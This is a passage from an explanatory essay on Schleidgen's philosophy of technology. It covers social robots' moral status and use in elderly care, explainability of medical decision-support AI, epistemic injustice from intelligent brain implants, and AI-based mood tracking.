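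The point about moral subjects is plausible. It makes little sense to blame someone for failing to do their part if they cannot understand the task or what others expect of them. But the point about moral patients does not follow. A newborn baby has no psychological theory of other people, and a laboratory mouse has no joint projects with the researcher, yet both can suffer, and most people think this is enough to make them moral patients. Under Gallagher's theory, the baby might count as a partner in interaction because its face and movements show what it feels, but a fish would be much harder to include. A robot's lack of joint interaction would show that it has no moral status only if such interaction were necessary for moral status, not just sufficient, and Schleidgen and Friedrich do not argue that it is necessary.

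Philosophers usually argue about the moral status of robots on grounds other than mutual understanding. According to *Social Robots and Society*, a person's position depends either on whether they think robots can have, imitate or represent morally relevant properties, or on how people relate to robots. On the first approach, Schleidgen and Friedrich may still be right that robots are not moral patients, but the reason would be that robots feel nothing rather than that mutual understanding is missing. *Understanding Sophia?* (2022), for example, ties subjectivity to being a living organism. On the second approach, a resident's long attachment to Paro could be a reason to treat the robot seal with some care, regardless of what it understands.

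### Imitation in elderly care

Robots without moral status could still change how people see one another. "Imitating the Human", a 2022 paper by the Hagen group, examines this possibility. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, designers make social robots behave in emotional, intelligent and autonomous ways so that people will form intimate relationships with them, for instance in elderly care. People usually think reciprocal interaction requires these qualities, so imitating them may affect what people understand by social interaction. The paper therefore compares the technical operations behind the robots' behaviour with the human qualities they imitate. For example, a robot might smile because its software has classified a face as smiling, whereas a person who smiles back is usually pleased.

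Many older people and carers seem well aware of the difference. In *Does Humanness Matter?*, an interview study about the humanoid robot Pepper, one professional caregiver said the machine "will never be able to build a relationship". An older participant said it had no human emotions and that nobody could implant them. Participants also thought Pepper was bad at picking up subtle cues and holding open-ended conversations. They gave these opinions when an interviewer asked them to reflect, and someone with dementia who holds Paro every afternoon may respond quite differently.

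The benefits of such robots are also uncertain. *Navigating the discourse on the use of social robot Pepper* cites a systematic review of 23 randomized trials in which robot pets had no clear effect on depressive symptoms, and it mentions concerns that they infantilize older people.

### Does "for the time being" still hold?

Schleidgen and Friedrich published their paper in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Robots that run on language models have since overcome some of the limits they had in mind. Such a robot can hold an open-ended conversation, infer from a passing remark that someone is frightened, and explain what it is about to do. Training on vast amounts of human writing, which is full of everyday psychology, supplies much of the tacit knowledge that theory-theory requires.

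The other requirements are harder to meet. Theory-theory, as Schleidgen and Friedrich apply it, also requires the robot to have desires and emotions. Simulation theory requires it to have a mind enough like ours to simulate ours, but a robot might talk fluently about fear without ever having felt it. For Gallagher, the robot would need to be embodied as humans are, which a better language model cannot provide.

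Engineers treat joint action as a skill they can test. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for robots in everyday situations, lists it as one of 15 skills of social intelligence. Its example is carrying a table together, where the partners have to anticipate each other's movements and coordinate their contributions. A robot that did this well would satisfy the definition that Schleidgen and Friedrich started from and, for that task, probably their condition of sufficient understanding too. In elderly care, however, there are still no autonomous robots that can adapt to older people's varied social, emotional, physical and medical needs, according to *Navigating the discourse on the use of social robot Pepper*.

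Better conversation also makes it easier for people to project understanding onto a robot. The ethics centre at the University of Tübingen, where Schleidgen was once a doctoral student, warns that conversational systems use people's expectations of each other, such as that a speaker is truthful and wants mutual understanding. People could tell from Pepper's stilted conversation that something was missing. It is much harder for them to know whether a robot that always has a sensible reply understands them or whether they are only assuming it does.

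## What does he ask of AI in medicine?

Decision support systems suggest a diagnosis, prognosis or treatment to a doctor. Many rely on deep learning, in which software derives its own rules from many examples. Even the developers often can't explain how such a system reached a particular result, so people call it a black box. People therefore often demand that medical AI be explainable, meaning that people can understand how it reaches its output.

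Schleidgen (2023) asks in *Trust Through Explanation?* who needs to understand AI in medicine. In this extended abstract for a talk at a computer ethics conference in Chicago, he mostly announces what he will argue. Neither PhilPeople's list of his work, which runs to 2026, nor the Hagen chair's list contains a full version.

### Explanations for doctors rather than patients

Schleidgen examines two arguments for explainability. The first is that if people could understand AI systems, they could find out why one gives poor, unsafe or unfair results and correct it. Patients who knew this would trust the systems more, which would also be good for their relationship with their doctor. The second is that patients can give informed consent only if they know enough about what they are agreeing to, and they cannot know enough about a black box.

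He also cites three "workflow disruptions", ways in which doctors' habits can make a system's faults worse:

- Decision-making passivity: doctors adopt the system's diagnosis without reviewing it.
- Automation complacency: when the system's diagnosis matches their own, doctors do not verify it.
- Alert fatigue: doctors stop taking the system's warnings of possible disease seriously.

Passive and complacent doctors rely on the system too much, and doctors with alert fatigue rely on it too little. An explanation that simply made doctors more trusting might therefore help with alert fatigue but worsen passivity and complacency.

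Schleidgen responds to the second argument that the systems need not be explainable to patients, which he says follows from our reasons for using them. The abstract mentions the hope that AI will answer some questions faster and better than doctors and make up for staff shortages. A woman deciding whether software should read her mammogram, for instance, would want to know whether it finds more tumours than a radiologist alone and how often it raises a false alarm. She can weigh both without knowing how the software works.

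The doctor, however, has to give the patient these reasons. Schleidgen therefore revises the first argument and holds that the systems must be explainable to doctors "in a specific sense", one that lets them give patients reasons for using the systems.

He does not say what that sense is. He could mean that a doctor should be able to explain why the hospital uses the software at all, which requires good test results, and even a complete black box can have those. Or he could mean that she should be able to explain why the software flagged possible cancer in a particular patient, which requires knowing what it found in that patient's image. Schleidgen writes of reasons "regarding the use of such systems", which fits the first reading better, but on that reading he is hardly asking for explainability as most people understand it. The word "explainability" doesn't settle which he means, because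 it has no universal definition, as Blackman and Veerapen (2025) point out.

European law supports part of his position. From December 2027 at the earliest, the AI Act will require that the people overseeing a high-risk system, who in a hospital will often be doctors, can interpret its output correctly. But the Act and the EU's data protection rules also give patients grounds to ask for an explanation, without specifying what a meaningful one would contain.

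### When the doctor and the system disagree

Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler (2024) are more doubtful in *Percentages and reasons* about what explanations can do for doctors. They ask whether a doctor who uses a black box can bear "ultimate responsibility", meaning responsibility for countering the system's errors. Eva Winkler was one of Schleidgen's co-authors on his Heidelberg papers.

Suppose a doctor thinks a skin lesion is harmless and the software indicates a melanoma. If a colleague disagreed with her, both could point to the pattern of the lesion and give reasons. The software's result comes without reasons, so she can only consider how often it has been right. If it were always right, she should follow it. If it were right less often than she is, she could keep to her own view. If they were equally good, she could look again and then keep to her own view. The decision is difficult when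 the system is right more often than she is but not always. This is also the usual case, because high success rates are a main reason for wanting such systems.

In their example, the system is right in 95% of cases and the doctor in 85%. If the diagnosis is a simple yes or no and the two err independently, the system is right in about 77% of their disagreements. Deferring to it is then a sensible default, so Herrmann and colleagues go too far when they call the conflict rationally irresolvable. But a doctor who always deferred would still be wrong in almost a quarter of the disagreements, and she couldn't tell which ones.

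AI makes strange errors that a doctor cannot predict. One image classifier labelled a dragonfly a manhole cover with 99% probability. A doctor usually knows when a case is hard for her, for example when she is tired or an image looks unusual, but she does not know which cases are hard for the software. She has not seen its training data, and a change of camera that makes no difference to her may cause it to make mistakes.

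A common kind of explanation is the heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the result but doesn't show why they matter. If the map highlights tissue far from the suspected tumour, the software may have made a strange error, as when one system classified skin lesions as melanoma because of marks that doctors had drawn on the skin. But it may also have found a real connection that nobody knew about, since severe chronic diseases affect the whole body. Comparing similar cases from the training data could start a research project, but that isn't really the treating doctor's job.

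Herrmann and colleagues conclude that it may be better to limit the doctor's responsibility than to rely on explanations, though they accept that there are other arguments for explainability. Their criticism most weakens the second reading of Schleidgen's demand. A doctor can tell a patient honestly why the hospital uses a system, how well it performs and that it sometimes fails in odd ways, even if she cannot catch the failures herself. Finding and repairing faults, which the argument from trust was originally about, would then fall mainly to manufacturers and hospitals.

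### When there is no time to explain

Heart surgery doesn't leave time for a second opinion the way reading a scan does. Herrmann and colleagues describe software in development that recommends a stitching pattern while a surgeon repairs a heart valve. Another tool in development shows whether blood is reaching a surgical join. Without it, surgeons can only check their stitches and hope that it is. Herrmann and colleagues find it implausible to demand as much explanation from AI used during surgery as from AI that analyses images.

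Wabro, Herrmann and Winkler also take up this problem in *When time is of the essence* (2025). They recommend explainable systems only where neither scientific evidence nor the views of those involved count against using them in that setting. Wabro explains in *Could XAI harm patients in time-sensitive environments?* that the analysis drew on interviews with software engineers in computational cardiology. Explanations can contain errors, which a surgeon has no time to discover. A good black box may therefore be preferable to a poorly designed explainable system.

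Schleidgen's position works fairly well here, because a surgeon can give the patient reasons, the day before the operation, for using the software. It works less well in emergencies, when the patient may be unconscious, leaving the doctor with nobody to give reasons to. Schleidgen has since worked on time in medicine, co-writing a 2026 conference talk, *Dimensions of time in the context of diagnosis*, with Knochel, Henking, Friedrich and three others.

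### Do explanations help?

Ethicists disagree about whether medical AI must be explainable. Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024) reviewed scholars' reasons for and against in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*. They found no clear agreement on either adding explanations to an opaque system afterwards or using models that people can understand from the outset.

The evidence on what explanations do is also mixed. The dissertation *A Double-Edged Sword*, which includes three empirical studies, found that explanations can increase trust and understanding and encourage people to adopt medical AI, but that their effect is not straightforward. Wabro and colleagues cite recent studies in which explainable systems fell short of the promised improvements in doctors' performance, confidence and trust. More trust is also a doubtful measure of success, because an explanation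 can make doctors more passive by increasing their trust in a diagnosis whether or not it is correct.

Gerdes (2024), in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, proposes testing a system thoroughly, on past cases and then on new ones, and adding explanations for doctors and patients. According to *KEMAI Model Project*, a project description from the German philosophical association (DGPhil), researchers are also working on explanations that refer to medical guidelines. A doctor could then check whether a suggested diagnosis meets the established criteria and contest it if it doesn't. Such explanations would be good candidates for Schleidgen's "specific sense", because guidelines already consist of reasons that doctors use with each other and can put into plain words for a patient.

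Schleidgen and Friedrich also edited a special issue of *Ethik in der Medizin* on AI in medicine and nursing in 2023, and in 2024 they wrote the editorial for an issue of the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics* on the ethics of medical AI. Wolkenstein contributed to the 2024 issue and, according to an LMU publication list (2025), had already asked in the Hagen group's volume on human–machine interaction whether algorithm-based decisions have to be explainable.

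### Brain devices and epistemic injustice

The software in a brain device may contradict a patient about the patient's own mind. In *How intelligent neurotechnology can be epistemically unjust*, Schleidgen, Friedrich and Wolkenstein (2022) argue that "behavioral intelligent neurotechnology", a class of brain devices with learning software, has features that are likely to cause epistemic injustice. They develop the argument through four fictional scenarios.

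*Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* summarizes two forms of this injustice that the philosopher Miranda Fricker distinguished. In testimonial injustice, listeners discount what someone says because of a prejudice about, for example, the speaker's gender or ethnicity. In hermeneutical injustice, prejudice has shaped a society's shared concepts, so some people lack the means to understand their own experience or explain it to others.

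Advisory implants for epilepsy detect signs of a coming seizure and tell the user what to do. A teacher's implant might predict a seizure just before a lesson. She has had epilepsy for twenty years, recognizes her own warning signs and feels none, but the head teacher believes the device and sends her home. If this happens often, people may stop asking her how she feels. In *Why Won't You Listen To Me?*, Tacca and Gilbert (2023) warn of a related danger, that the predictions of such devices may replace the user's own choice.

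Perhaps nobody has wronged the teacher as a knower. If the implant predicts seizures much better than she does, the head teacher has good reason to believe it and can give her word less weight without prejudice. The case that she has been treated unjustly is stronger if people overrate the device because it looks objective, or underrate her because she has a brain disorder. It is stronger still if nobody can check the prediction. She is then in much the same position as the doctor who disagrees with a black box, but she has less authority and the disagreement is about her own body.

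The hermeneutical form is easier to miss. Suppose the teacher has felt unlike herself since the operation, but the device and the clinic's questionnaires record only seizures and side effects. Her complaint fits none of their categories, so it may never reach the people who could adjust the implant.

Researchers can also cause such injustice even when the device has no faults. *Participant Engagement, Epistemic Injustice, and Early-Phase Implanted Neural Device Research* argues that researchers wrong the people who test new implants if they ask for their insights and then change nothing in response.

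Schleidgen, Friedrich and Wolkenstein included a German version of their paper in their 2023 collection on epistemic injustice, alongside texts that had shaped the debate and newer work on its consequences. Schleidgen also co-wrote a 2026 review of neuroethics that touches on a related concern. In the abstract on PhilPeople, he and his co-authors compare the field with a 2018 review and find that neuroethicists are paying more attention to diversity, including which social groups are under- or overrepresented. This matters for the teacher too, because software trained on few people like her may be wrong about her more often.

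### Tracking one's own mind

Apps can record a user's moods, beliefs and behaviour and suggest ways to change them. In *KI-gestützte Selbstvermessung der Psyche*, Friedrich, Seifert and Schleidgen (2021) accept that AI-based self-tracking could help with diagnosis, prevention and therapy, and set out what to weigh against these benefits.

Three of their five concerns are about effects that could help or harm users. An app may strengthen people's ability to run their own lives, for instance by showing someone that poor sleep comes before each bad week, but it may also weaken that ability by steering them with constant prompts. It may improve their self-knowledge, or alienate them from their feelings if they start checking a graph to find out how they are. People may welcome taking charge of their own mental health, but it can also become a burden, especially if others blame those who fail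 to manage it.

The fourth concern is what anyone can know from an AI application's results, which again raises the problems of the black box. The fifth is that developers must decide what counts as a mood, a symptom or an improvement. If they make calm the goal, they assume a view of how people ought to feel, which a grieving user may reasonably reject. Meister, Pritz and colleagues (2025) have since studied how such ideals appear in practice. In *On the Visuality of Mood Tracking Apps*, they compared the icons and welcome screens of two popular apps, one for private use and one for workplaces, over five years.

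### Toolmaker, deficient being or cyborg?

Philosophers have long described human beings through their relation to technology. Seifert, Friedrich and Schleidgen (2022), in *On Humans and Machines*, ask whether three of these descriptions still fit people who use "intelligent" neurotechnology.

*Homo faber* is the human being as a maker and user of tools. Seifert and her co-authors find that this idea cannot adequately describe the new devices. One likely reason is that a hammer does nothing until somebody picks it up, whereas an implant that learns from and responds to its user's brain activity works without the user doing anything.

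The idea of the "deficient being", associated with the German philosopher Arnold Gehlen, is that humans have weak instincts and few natural weapons, and make up for this with technology and culture. The idea suits an implant that restores a lost ability, such as movement after a stroke, much better than it suits a device that predicts its user's moods. No human ever had the ability to do what the second device does, so it is odd to call the lack of it a deficiency.

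The cyborg, part organism and part machine, is a better model. Seifert, Friedrich and Schleidgen think it captures several aspects of today's neurotechnology, but not all of them, and they call for new models. The cyborg is also close to the "fusion" that the Hagen group describes in its research programme. The teacher's implant shows one possible gap. A cyborg's technology is part of the cyborg, but the output of the teacher's implant can conflict with what she says, and other people may trust it over her word.
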